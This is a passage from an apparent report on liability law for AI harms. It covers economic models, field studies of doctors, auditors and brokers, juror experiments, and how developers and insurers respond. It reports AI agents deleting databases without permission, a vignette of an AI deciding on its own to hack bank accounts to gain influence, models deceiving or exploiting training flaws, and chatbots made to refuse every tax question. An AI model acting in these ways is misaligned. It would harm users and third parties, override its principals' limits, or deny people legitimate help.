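Suppose a single flaw in the AI example could harm all million users at once, rather than errors harming them separately. The flaw would cost each user $1,000, or $1 billion in total, and its probability is 2 percent if the developer is careless and 1 percent if it is careful. The expected harm is the same as before, so the $4 million checks are still worth buying.

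A developer with $300 million in assets would not buy the checks under strict liability, because they cost $4 million and would reduce its expected payment by only $3 million, from 2 percent of its assets to 1 percent. Under negligence, it would buy them if a careless developer had to pay for the whole loss, because taking care would then remove its liability and save it an expected $6 million. A developer needs at least $400 million in assets to take care under strict liability, but only $200 million under negligence. For a risk that could bankrupt the developer, negligence may therefore produce more care than strict liability.

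Insurance could make up for missing assets, but such a developer has little reason to buy it. If it took out full cover for $1 billion, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A legislature could require insurance, which works well if insurers can observe how careful a developer is. They would charge about $20 million without the checks and $10 million with them, so the developer would buy the checks. If insurers cannot observe the developer's care, insurance removes whatever incentive the developer had to be careful.

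A legislature could also keep poorly funded firms out of the market. Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005) that this may exclude some firms that ought to operate. For example, a start-up with $50 million might offer a service worth far more than the harm it could cause.

A tax on expected harm does not require large reserves. The developer would pay $20 million a year without the checks and $10 million with them, whether or not the flaw appeared. Like Weil's punitive damages, the tax requires someone to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened.

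Courts can sometimes hold a richer company liable as well. If a small tax firm cannot pay for its chatbot's mistakes, the developer of the underlying model may be able to, and may also know more about how to prevent them. Shavell gives the same two reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause. The disadvantage is more litigation, since there are more companies to sue.

### Care that courts cannot see

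Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm the developer caused. Under negligence, it must also judge what the developer did and what it should have done. Shavell shows that negligence gives no incentive to take precautions the court cannot observe, such as looking in the mirror often while driving, because they cannot affect the verdict.

Suppose half the extra errors come from the missing checks and the other half from poor supervision of the system's training. A court can easily tell whether the developer bought the checks, but may be unable to judge the supervision. Under a negligence rule, the developer therefore fixes only the first half. Many precautions against misalignment are probably also hard for a court to judge, such as how closely staff look for signs that a model is exploiting flaws in its training. Good records would let courts judge more of them.

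The basic model assumes that spending more on care reduces the risk. That is reasonable for errors such as quoting outdated tax rates, but may be false for some kinds of deception. If no known precaution works, negligence liability has little effect unless a court decides that releasing the system was itself careless. Strict liability would still make the developer charge more, release less or pay for research into a solution.

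Shavell's model also assumes that firms are identical competitors that maximise profit and know the probabilities. A real developer may not know its error rate, or may care more about releasing a model before its rivals than about a lawsuit three years later. In theory, the hypothetical developer changes its behaviour at a claim rate of 40 percent, but only evidence from real firms can show how they respond.

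### Regulation instead of liability

A regulator can require checks before anyone loses money. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more than regulators about the risks of their own systems, which favours liability. Suppose a second developer has better training data, so that only 1.2 percent of its recommendations are wrong even without the checks. A $4 check would then prevent only $2 of expected harm. A regulator that cannot tell the two developers apart and requires checks from both will waste $2 on each of the second developer's recommendations. Under strict liability, each developer would decide for itself whether to run the checks, and the second would rightly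 skip them.

Liability can also cost less to enforce than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to inspect firms that may never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, makes this argument for negligence in particular.

Regulation often has an advantage over liability for AI harms, because few victims will sue over small losses or losses they never notice, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally an advantage. A regulator could require basic precautions from every developer, such as isolating dangerous tests, while liability would give those with better information a reason to do more.

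Deterrence depends partly on whether a developer that obeys the regulator can still be sued. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable court decisions discourage innovation and other useful activity, so compliance with safety standards should reduce a firm's liability and in some situations remove it. This could help a developer whose product benefits many people besides its customers. But it would be risky while regulators are still learning what to require, because a developer that complied with a rule allowing a 2 percent error rate would have no legal reason to spend the $4 million.

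## Field studies of liability in medicine, auditing and financial advice

American states have different liability rules for doctors, auditors and financial advisers, and they change them at different times. Researchers can therefore compare people who do the same work under different laws. These comparisons are useful because economists cannot run an experiment that makes half the AI developers in a country liable for bad advice and exempts the rest.

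Many field studies of liability use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose hospital injuries rise by 12 percent in states that limit malpractice awards, and by 5 percent over the same years in states that do not. Researchers using this method attribute the other 7 percentage points to the limit, because they assume that injuries would otherwise have risen by the same percentage in both groups. Their estimate will be wrong if the states that limited awards also cut hospital budgets at the same time.

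### Retirement savings on two sides of a border

Americans who want advice about retirement savings may see an investment adviser or a broker-dealer without knowing the difference. Federal law makes investment advisers fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests first. Broker-dealers often earn commission on what they sell and have traditionally had a weaker duty, but courts in some states treat them as fiduciaries too.

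Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used this difference between states to compare sales of deferred annuities in counties on either side of state borders. A deferred annuity is a contract under which a saver pays an insurer now for an income later. People in neighbouring counties tend to have similar incomes and needs, so a difference in what they buy is more likely to come from the law.

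The duty raised the risk-adjusted return on clients' annuities by about 0.25 percentage points. If that gain recurs every year, someone who invests $100,000 for 20 years at 3.25 percent instead of 3 percent ends up with about $9,000 more. The duty also reduced the number of broker-dealer firms by about 16 percent.

These two results may be connected. A fiduciary duty can make bad advice more expensive for firms to give, so that brokers recommend better products. It can also raise firms' fixed costs, for example by requiring more compliance staff. If those costs drive out the firms that gave the worst advice, average quality rises even if the remaining brokers recommend the same products as before. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found that both mattered. In their simulations, making the duty stricter continued to improve advice.

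The simulations are less certain than the border comparison, because they concern duties stricter than any in the data. The study also covers only annuities, which are complicated and carry high commissions, so a duty may do more good there than for simple savings accounts.

It seems more likely that firms told their brokers to avoid products that would be hard to defend in a dispute. Frequent lawsuits probably do not explain the result, because few savers would notice a difference of a quarter of a percentage point and fewer still would sue over it. This suggests that a duty can change a firm's conduct even when hardly any client has a claim worth bringing, which is encouraging for deterring diffuse losses. But brokerages already have regulators and compliance departments, which can turn a legal duty into instructions to staff.

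### Auditors and the strangers who read their reports

Studies of auditing come closest to testing the *Ultramares* rule, under which a careless auditor owes no duty to an unknown lender. New York still largely follows that rule. Most states protect a limited group of people whom the auditor expects to rely on the accounts, and a few have protected anyone who might foreseeably rely on them.

A going-concern warning is an auditor's statement that a company may not survive the next year. Companies dislike these warnings because they can frighten off lenders, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to issue one. In *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) found that auditors were more likely to issue these warnings about financially distressed clients in states with high liability than in states with low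 liability.

Anantharaman and colleagues counted two rules as sources of liability: how easily third parties can sue an auditor for negligence, and how courts divide damages among several defendants. The second matters because an auditor's co-defendant is often a bankrupt client that cannot pay its share. They also studied two abrupt changes in auditors' liability to third parties, because a simple comparison of states could mislead if, say, companies in high-liability states were also in worse financial health.

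Whether extra warnings from auditors help lenders depends on which companies receive them. Suppose 20 of 100 distressed companies will fail, and auditors who fear lawsuits warn about 30 companies instead of 20. Lenders are better off if the ten extra companies include most of the failures that auditors used to miss. If all ten survive, the auditors have protected themselves but made it harder for ten viable companies to borrow.

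An earlier study has a similar limitation. Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (2012), analysed 3,107 loss reserves, the money insurers set aside for claims they expect to pay, from 1993 to 2004. The study covered only private insurers that operated in a single state, because auditors of other companies may also face liability under statutes. It concluded that auditors demand more cautious accounts in states where third parties can sue them more easily. Setting aside too much makes an insurer safer for its policyholders, but it also makes the accounts inaccurate, as setting aside too little does.

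Restatements, in which a company has to correct figures it has already published, are a better measure of accuracy. Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues, examines a rule that limits when an auditor sued by a third party can blame the client's own negligence. Some states rejected this rule between 2000 and 2015, which moved legal risk from auditors to their clients. The study found that the clients then paid higher audit fees and issued fewer restatements. The higher fees suggest that they were paying for more thorough audits, although fewer restatements could in principle mean that companies hid more errors.

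This result gives some support to the idea that a tax firm liable for its chatbot's errors would demand better work from the model's developer. However, a company writes its own accounts and can correct them, whereas the tax firm cannot correct the model.

Liability to third parties, which Cardozo worried would burden accountants, can also benefit the clients who pay them. Temple University's *What happens when auditors are sued?* reports that Barbara Su and coauthors found companies could borrow more easily when their auditors faced a higher risk of lawsuits. Auditors under this pressure produced better information, which lenders presumably trusted more.

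### Judging doctors by a higher standard

Medicine has by far the largest literature. Most of it deals with physical injury, but much of the harm doctors cause, like the harm AI advisers cause, comes from a wrong judgment about someone who was already at risk.

American courts mostly judge whether a doctor was negligent by what other doctors customarily do. Many states used to compare a doctor only with others in the same area, so a doctor in a region with poor care could meet the legal standard by giving poor care. About 16 states replaced this local standard with a national one between 1977 and 2005, most of them in the 1980s, according to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014).

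In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2015) used hospital records from the period to study what happened when states adopted a national standard of care. They separated states where care had been worse than the national average from states where it had been better. The new standard demanded more of doctors in the first group and arguably less in the second. They also studied caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a negligent doctor owes without changing what counts as negligence. They compare the change in standard to lowering a speed limit and the caps to reducing the fine for speeding.

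The table converts their basic estimates from logarithms into percentages. A fall in any measure means better care, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Measure | National standard, care initially worse | National standard, care initially better | Cap on pain-and-suffering damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | −7% | +5% | +0.8% (−5% to +7%) |
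| Avoidable hospital stays | −42% | −1% | −0.5% (−5% to +4%) |
| Severe tearing in childbirth | −33% | +5% | −7.5% (−15% to +1%) |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −33% | +12% | −4.8% (−11% to +2%) |

Care improved substantially where the law began to require more of doctors. The states with the highest rates of tearing in childbirth had been 68 percent above the national average, and the reform closed about half of that gap. Where the law began to require less, the changes were smaller and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so doctors apparently do not lower their standards just because the law allows it.

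Frakes and Jena checked whether states with unusually bad results would have improved anyway, and found that the gap did not begin to close until the law changed. But the evidence comes from few states, and some of the effects look too big for a change in a legal test. When Frakes and Jena gave more weight to states whose decision to reform was hard to predict, the estimated fall in avoidable hospital stays became noticeably smaller, though it remained large. Their published article, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (2016), says more cautiously that higher standards "may improve" treatment.

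The caps, by contrast, made little difference. Frakes and Jena think this is because the law mostly requires doctors to do what they already do, so a smaller penalty for departing from customary practice gives them little reason to abandon it.

The Hangzhou court's market-average test for chatbots has the same weakness as the local standard in medicine. The medical evidence suggests that a court would achieve more by requiring the best available practice than by awarding larger damages under the market-average test.

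### Smaller awards and more injuries

The best evidence that the size of awards matters comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). Zabinski and Black compared five states that introduced caps on pain-and-suffering damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not. Their data covered hospital patients from 1999 to 2010 and 22 kinds of avoidable harm. Each kind is rare, so they pooled all 22 to make an overall change easier to detect.

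*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that after caps on malpractice damages took effect, avoidable harm rose by 16 percent and malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31 percent. That is roughly a 5 percent rise in harm for every 10 percent cut in payouts. This ratio comes from one set of reforms in five states, so it may not apply well elsewhere.

An earlier draft had put the rise at 10 to 15 percent. Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed that draft on the law site Jotwell in 2015 and pointed out that hospital billing records miss some injuries and that another change in the five states could have caused the rise. The additional mistakes appeared gradually and were usually not fatal. Engstrom thought this could explain why earlier researchers, who often counted deaths soon after a reform, had found less of an effect.

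A 16 percent rise is outside all four ranges that Frakes and Jena estimated for damages caps. The two studies cover different years and injuries, so both could be right about the cases they examined, but they can't both describe the general effect of caps.

Reviews of the wider literature do not resolve the disagreement. A 2020 review of 37 studies by Michelle Mello and colleagues concluded that most found no significant link between a greater risk of liability and better care. Needleman objects that small studies of rare injuries will often miss a real effect, and that the estimates in all but one of the studies of legal reforms were consistent with worse care under weaker liability. Frakes and Jena's results fit that description only loosely, because three of their four basic estimates show care improving slightly after a cap on damages.

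Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, surveyed reviews of medicine, car accidents, defective products, workplace injuries and environmental damage. They found no conclusive evidence in any of these fields that liability deters or that it does not. The one exception was the liability of company directors to their shareholders, which is relevant to AI because the shareholders' losses are purely financial.

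A 2008 study of births by Currie and MacLeod found that caps on damages increased preventable complications of labour. Frakes and Jena cite this result correctly, but van Rooij and Brownlee report the opposite, that caps reduced these complications by 6 percent.

### Lost chances and late diagnoses

If lost-chance claims deter carelessness, care should improve when a state starts to allow them. Research has concentrated on their cost instead. *Whose Loss is It Anyway* (Koch, 2010) examined the doctrine's effects on lawsuits and malpractice insurance. Opponents fear that it raises both, which is partly why New Hampshire's legislature abolished lost-chance claims after the state's supreme court had accepted them. However, the doctrine does not appear to increase litigation or premiums.

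That helps the case for extending the doctrine to AI, but it also casts doubt on how much the doctrine deters. If insurers do not charge more where patients can claim for lost chances, they presumably expect to pay little extra, and a liability that costs almost nothing gives doctors almost no new reason to be careful. The explanation may be that partial damages are often too small to attract a lawyer. A patient who loses a 10 percent chance of avoiding a $200,000 loss would receive $20,000, and the cost of an expert witness and a trial could easily use that up.

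Frakes and Jena also studied cancer screening, which matters here because a late cancer diagnosis is the typical lost-chance case. Using about a million survey responses from women aged 40 to 75, they estimated that caps on damages changed the share who had recently had a mammogram by 0.3 percentage points, and the true change was probably no larger than 1.5 points in either direction. Screening increased when states raised the standard of care, but that comparison comes from only one or two states.

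### From a doctor's patients to a model's users

Liability has only a weak effect on individual doctors. According to Engstrom, only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims receives nothing. At that rate of suing, a doctor who carelessly injures one patient a year can expect a lawsuit about every 50 years. Insurance pays most of the valid claims that succeed, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on that doctor's own record.

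An AI developer differs because it makes one training decision for all its users. If careless errors by its chatbot cost 100,000 people money each year and 2 percent of them file claims, the developer faces 2,000 claims a year. It can forecast the cost of those claims and compare it with the cost of better testing, much as firms do in economic models. Correcting the model also protects every later user, whereas a doctor who learns from a lawsuit improves only one practice.

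Liability can be predictable but still too small to make a developer take precautions. In the example of a million AI recommendations, the developer would pay for the $4 million checks under proportional liability only if the claim rate reached 40 percent, so a 2 percent rate would be far too low.

Claims may also arrive too late to change the model that caused the harm. Zabinski and Black found that hospital safety declined gradually over several years after the caps, and rising liability might take as long to improve it. Developers replace their models much faster than that. By the time a court rules on a wrong answer, the model that gave it may be out of use, and the judgment would then matter only if it changed how the company tests later models.

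Doctors and auditors have reasons besides liability to take care. They can lose their licences, and American hospitals can look up a doctor's malpractice payments in a national database even when an insurer has paid them. Some of the improvement in these studies probably comes from fear for their careers, which insurance cannot remove. An AI developer needs no licence to give tax advice. It has a reputation to protect, but the public has no comparable record of what each developer has paid for its models' mistakes.

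The studies differ in how closely they match the change that reformers want for AI. Damage caps somewhat reduce an existing liability. Allowing strangers to sue AI developers for pure economic loss would create liability where there is now almost none, which is closer to making brokers fiduciaries or extending an auditor's duty to unknown lenders. Studies of those changes report more consistent improvements than studies of caps, but they are fewer and newer, and researchers have had less time to find fault with them.

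Liability can also make professionals defensive. Some of the research that van Rooij and Brownlee reviewed found that after states capped damages, doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests and more doctors were willing to practise there, though other reviews found mixed results. A chatbot developer could respond to liability by having its model refuse all tax questions or add a warning to every answer. This would reduce wrong answers, but a refusal, like a going-concern warning, is only valuable in the right cases, and refusing every question would leave people without help they could have used.

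The doctors in Frakes and Jena's study could improve by copying better practice from elsewhere in the country. AI developers can reduce ordinary errors in the same way, for instance by checking tax rates against an official source, as their more careful competitors do. They have less to copy for misaligned behaviour, because no developer can reliably prevent it.

The brokers knew which annuities paid the highest commissions and could stop recommending them. A developer that trains its chatbot to favour advertisers' products could also stop, and a duty to users would probably influence that choice. But if a model has learned to deceive people without anyone intending it to, the developer may not know about the problem or how to remove it. It is hard to infer how much liability would help in that case from brokers and doctors, who mostly already knew what better advice or treatment looked like.

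## Experiments with mock jurors and other participants

Experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, such as whether a lawsuit is possible, and see how people respond, whereas field studies follow professionals who face many pressures at once. In some experiments, participants divide the fault for an AI accident, which in a real case would decide how much a company pays. Others test whether the threat of having to pay makes people more careful.

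### From fault to damages

When several parties share the blame for an accident, an American jury normally assigns each a percentage of the fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and the jury finds her 10 percent at fault, an AI company 20 percent and the person who used its system 70 percent.

Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the victim's damages by her share of the fault, so she can recover $90,000. In most states that use this rule, a victim whose share reaches 50 or 51 percent gets nothing. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland and a few other states still apply, she gets nothing if she was even 1 percent at fault.

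If the user has no money, the company still owes only its own $20,000 under proportionate liability, but under joint and several liability the plaintiff can collect the whole $90,000 from the company. Some states allow this only against a defendant who bears most of the fault.

### Blame for a machine that cannot pay

An AI system cannot be a defendant, but people may blame it anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in fictional accident cases. Each person judged two of four cases, which produced 398 records. The victim lost $100,000 in every case.

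In one accident, a scammer used a cloned voice to convince a man that someone had kidnapped his wife. In another, a man with a kidney condition ignored a warning in an AI diet plan, fasted on a friend's advice and ended up in hospital. In the third, a publisher cancelled a novelist's book deal after a friend of his uploaded the unpublished book to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for other users. In the last, a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website, and the agent deleted a neighbouring shop's records from a server the two businesses shared.

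Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the law does not recognise an AI system as a person, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the final phase, participants learned some of the rules above and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

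In the first phase, 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system for at least one accident. Participants blamed it most often when it had leaked the book (40 percent of records) or deleted the data (37 percent). One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data without asking, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. People who thought AI systems had feelings or self-control were hardly more likely to blame them.

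Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked book in the same way: 10 percent to the author, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, each handled its 15 percent differently. The table shows what the company would owe under each verdict, after deducting the author's share.

| New verdict (author / company / user) | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability, if the user cannot pay | Joint and several liability only at 51% fault or more, if the user cannot pay |
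|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes the AI's whole share (10 / 55 / 35) | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion (12 / 47 / 41) | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Author and user take more (25 / 30 / 45) | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under proportionate liability, the company owes $25,000 less under the last verdict than under the first. Suppose that asking users for permission before training on their files would have cost $40,000 and prevented the leak. A company would ask if it expected to owe $55,000, but not if it expected to owe $30,000. Joint and several liability stops the company from saving money when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but the company still owes less because of the 15 points of blame that moved to the author. In a state with contributory negligence, the author would recover nothing under any of these verdicts.

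How often blame "leaks" in this way depends on the standard for how the AI's share should be reassigned. If the standard is that the company should take the whole share, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73 percent). If the standard is that everyone's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 records (27 percent).

The higher figure assumes that a company should be liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee. In a Pennsylvania case cited by Nguyen and colleagues, a jury found an employee 19 percent at fault and the employer 45 percent, and the court held the employer liable for all 64 percent. No such rule exists for AI, and Ramakrishnan rejects it as a general solution. The 27 percent is better evidence that people actively shift blame, because the other measure also includes people who only rescaled their earlier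 answers.

Some of that shifting may have been correct. About a quarter of the records that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and diet cases, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote so that the company had not contributed to the harm. A juror who moved the AI's share to the careless user or victim in those cases was arguably following the law.

### Thresholds and invented fault

Nguyen and colleagues used the calculator in the final phase to test whether people change their findings to help a victim. For example, someone who had found a victim 60 percent at fault could lower that figure to 49 so that he could recover damages. For comparison, a third of participants learned only rules without thresholds. The rest learned one of four rules with a threshold: contributory negligence, the 50 percent bar on victims, joint and several liability for any defendant at fault, or joint and several liability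 only for defendants at least 51 percent at fault.

People crossed a threshold in 10 of 258 records (3.9 percent), compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group (2.3 percent). None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they made findings on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

None of those who did cross the threshold mentioned the money. One raised the company's share for the leaked book from 10 percent to exactly 51, assuming that the company had led the user to think the file would be safe, though the scenario contained no such assurance. Another lowered a victim's share from 50 percent to 49 and gave the same reasons as before.

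Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could safely impose joint and several liability on companies and users who are careless with generative AI, because juries would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. Their most relevant evidence comes from 58 records in which participants found the company blameless before learning about this rule. Only two of those findings changed afterwards.

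That is reassuring, but participants were not told whether the user could pay. A real jury may see an injured person, a user with no savings and a company worth billions. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Eli Best and John Donohue's 2012 comparison of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault in states where doing so would bar the victim from recovering damages. Other differences between the states could explain this, but it suggests that real juries may respond to thresholds more than online participants do.

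The participants all had a university degree, and they decided alone, without hearing lawyers or other jurors. They applied tests of carelessness and causation but not of duty. A judge might dismiss the kidnapping and book cases before a jury divided the fault, because both victims suffered pure economic loss. Since a single company had built and supplied each AI system, the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer, as Colorado's new law requires in discrimination cases.

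### Misuse and misalignment

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants about an AI system that commits a crime on its own initiative, which none of those four accidents involved. In the basic story, a man asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack into hundreds of bank accounts.

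One experiment with about 160 people varied how much the AI decided. Participants rated how much the AI and the user had each caused the losses and how much each deserved blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Version of the story | AI: cause | AI: blame | User: cause | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
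| AI seeks money to gain influence and chooses to hack | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |

Participants mostly blamed the user for misuse and the AI for misalignment. It made no clear difference whether the AI chose only the method or the goal as well. Since an AI cannot pay damages, a court would have the most blame to reassign in cases of misalignment.

Another experiment added a careless developer. In the misuse version, tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the developer 78 for cause, close to the user's 86 and well above the AI's 54. In the misalignment version, the developer had not done enough security testing. The user's rating for cause was 38, compared with 51 in the earlier experiment, even though this user had also left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

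People are evidently willing to hold a developer responsible for a misaligned system if they hear what the developer did wrong. They rated the developer about equally responsible whether it ignored bad test results or failed to test properly. If jurors do the same, a developer gains little by avoiding tests whose results could become evidence against it. However, the user's instructions also differed between the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

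The way lawyers describe a system could matter too. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating as a cause in the misalignment version fell to 25, although his actions were the same.

These ratings cannot be converted into damages, because they did not have to add up to 100 and participants could assign the AI as much blame as they liked. If the AI's blame was rated 74, liability for it could fall on the developer, the user or the bank.

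### Whether people take more care

*Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012) tested whether the threat of a lawsuit deters people from taking risks. More than 700 first-year law students each read one of four descriptions of the law, assigned at random, and rated how likely they were to do various risky things, such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets. Students who read that they might face a criminal fine were much less willing to take the risks. Those who read that someone might sue them were about as willing as those who faced no legal consequences.

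John Goldberg, reviewing an earlier draft for Jotwell, objected that the wording made liability sound like a fee for permitted conduct, whereas negligence law forbids carelessness. The students in the lawsuit group read that there were no "laws or rules against" the activity, only that they might have to pay for injuries. A laboratory study, Engel and Eisenberg's *Unpacking Negligence Liability* (2016), supports his objection. It separated three things a court does: stating what it expects of people, disapproving of those who fall short, and ordering them to pay. Each had its own effect on behaviour. Another limitation of the student study is that participants were predicting what they would do and had no money at stake.

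Players in laboratory games have money at stake. In a 1990 game by Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter, described in Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard's *Incentivized Torts* (2021), 113 people chose how much to spend on care, and more care made an accident less likely. Under strict liability, a player paid a fixed sum whenever an accident happened. Under negligence, a player paid only if an accident happened and the player had spent less than an announced standard.

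Players under negligence settled on the required level of care. Under strict liability, they at first spent more than was worthwhile and later spent less. This suggests that people find it easier to meet a clear standard than to work out the best level of care themselves, an advantage of negligence that the basic economic model omits. But AI developers have no such announced standard for preventing deception or unauthorised hacking.

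A later game, reported in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012), also included victims and a version without liability. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both produced more care than no liability. The improvement was much smaller than theory predicts, mainly because players spent a good deal on safety even when they owed nothing. Players also took no less care when they were too poor to compensate the victims, which contradicts Shavell's account of defendants who cannot pay. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2022), however, found that insolvency led to too little spending on safety in a game where two firms shared liability.

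Sharing liability can also weaken deterrence when everyone is able to pay. In the game that Dillbary and colleagues ran with more than 200 people, four players could each keep 24 tokens or swap them for 35. If anyone swapped, a fifth player lost 24 tokens, and those who had swapped split the 24 tokens of compensation equally. A player who swapped alone ended up with 35 − 24 = 11 tokens. Two who swapped ended up with 23 each, three with 27 and four with 29, so swapping left players better off only if at least three did it. In the version without a story, 92 percent were willing to swap if two others did, and 96 percent if three others did.

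Dillbary and colleagues conclude that group liability can encourage wrongdoing, but in their experiment the victim lost 24 tokens however many players joined in. When all four swapped, they had 116 tokens between them after paying full compensation, compared with 96 if nobody had swapped, so they gained without leaving the victim worse off. If each extra player had caused another 24 tokens of harm, each would have owed 24 and done better not to swap. The conclusion therefore applies to developers whose models all contribute to one fixed loss, but not when every additional careless model misleads more users.

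Jurors are ordinary people, so a company can learn something from experiments on blame about the verdicts it might face. The deterrence experiments are harder to apply, because a law student deciding whether to lend a boat has little in common with an AI company deciding whether to delay a release. The company has lawyers who estimate what claims will cost. It may also have an insurer, and van Rooij and Brownlee point out that insurers try to reduce risk by monitoring their clients.

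## How developers and insurers respond, and how far misbehaviour can be reduced

An AI company that expects to pay for harm can make its product safer, but it can also buy insurance, rewrite its terms of use or pay the damages. Liability reduces misaligned behaviour only if the company decides to change the product and knows how.

### Product changes after lawsuits and complaints

Developers have changed their chatbots soon after families sued over injuries and deaths. The table lists the main changes at Character Technologies and OpenAI, along with other pressures on each company at the time.

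| Date | Change | Lawsuit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character Technologies announces stricter models for minors and a reminder after an hour of chatting | Megan Garcia sues the same day | National press coverage of her son's death |
| 12 December 2024 | Character Technologies announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation the same day |
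| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Adam Raine's parents had sued on 26 August | The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into seven companies on 11 September |
| 29 October 2025 | Character Technologies announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | More families had sued in September | Two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before |

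The dates fit the idea that lawsuits deter, but each change also came amid press coverage, an inquiry or a proposed law. The first came on the day Garcia sued, and the work must have begun earlier because a company can hardly design such changes in a day. Character Technologies mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the October 2025 change.

Comparing similar companies, only some of which faced lawsuits, would be more informative. Meta offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, in response to a Reuters investigation and a Senate inquiry rather than a wrongful-death suit. Publicity and political pressure can apparently produce similar changes without such a suit.

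Financial losses have also led to changes, but mostly without a lawsuit. In April 2025, a support bot for the coding tool Cursor wrongly told customers that a subscription worked on only one device. After some customers cancelled, Cursor's makers apologised and began labelling AI-written support emails. That July, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Within days, Replit's chief executive said the company was starting to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Both companies' customers could complain to a large audience and take their money elsewhere, which a stranger harmed by someone else's agent cannot do.

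The effects of actual claims are harder to see. Days after the Air Canada ruling, reporters noticed that the chatbot was gone from the airline's website. The airline is unlikely to have removed it over a bill for C$812, but might have done so out of embarrassment. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. But the company said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, so the policy mainly affects who is to blame when a user relies on such advice.

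One economic claim changed a developer's conduct. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files as part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But the authors who sued could rely on copyright law's minimum damages, and the settlement changed how Anthropic stored books rather than how Claude behaves. There is no clear case of a developer making a model more accurate or honest because somebody sued over a purely financial loss.

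### What insurers will cover

Insurers could help courts deter carelessness by charging careless companies more, but many are trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions that let insurers remove generative AI claims from general liability policies. These took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion for any use, development or deployment of AI, meant for policies that cover directors and professionals. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions.

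The Berkley exclusion matters more for financial losses. General liability insurance mainly covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, which under standard wording does not include electronic data, so it would seldom have paid for bad tax advice or a deleted database. A tax firm would instead rely on errors and omissions insurance, which covers clients' losses from poor professional work. If that policy excludes AI, the firm must pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself.

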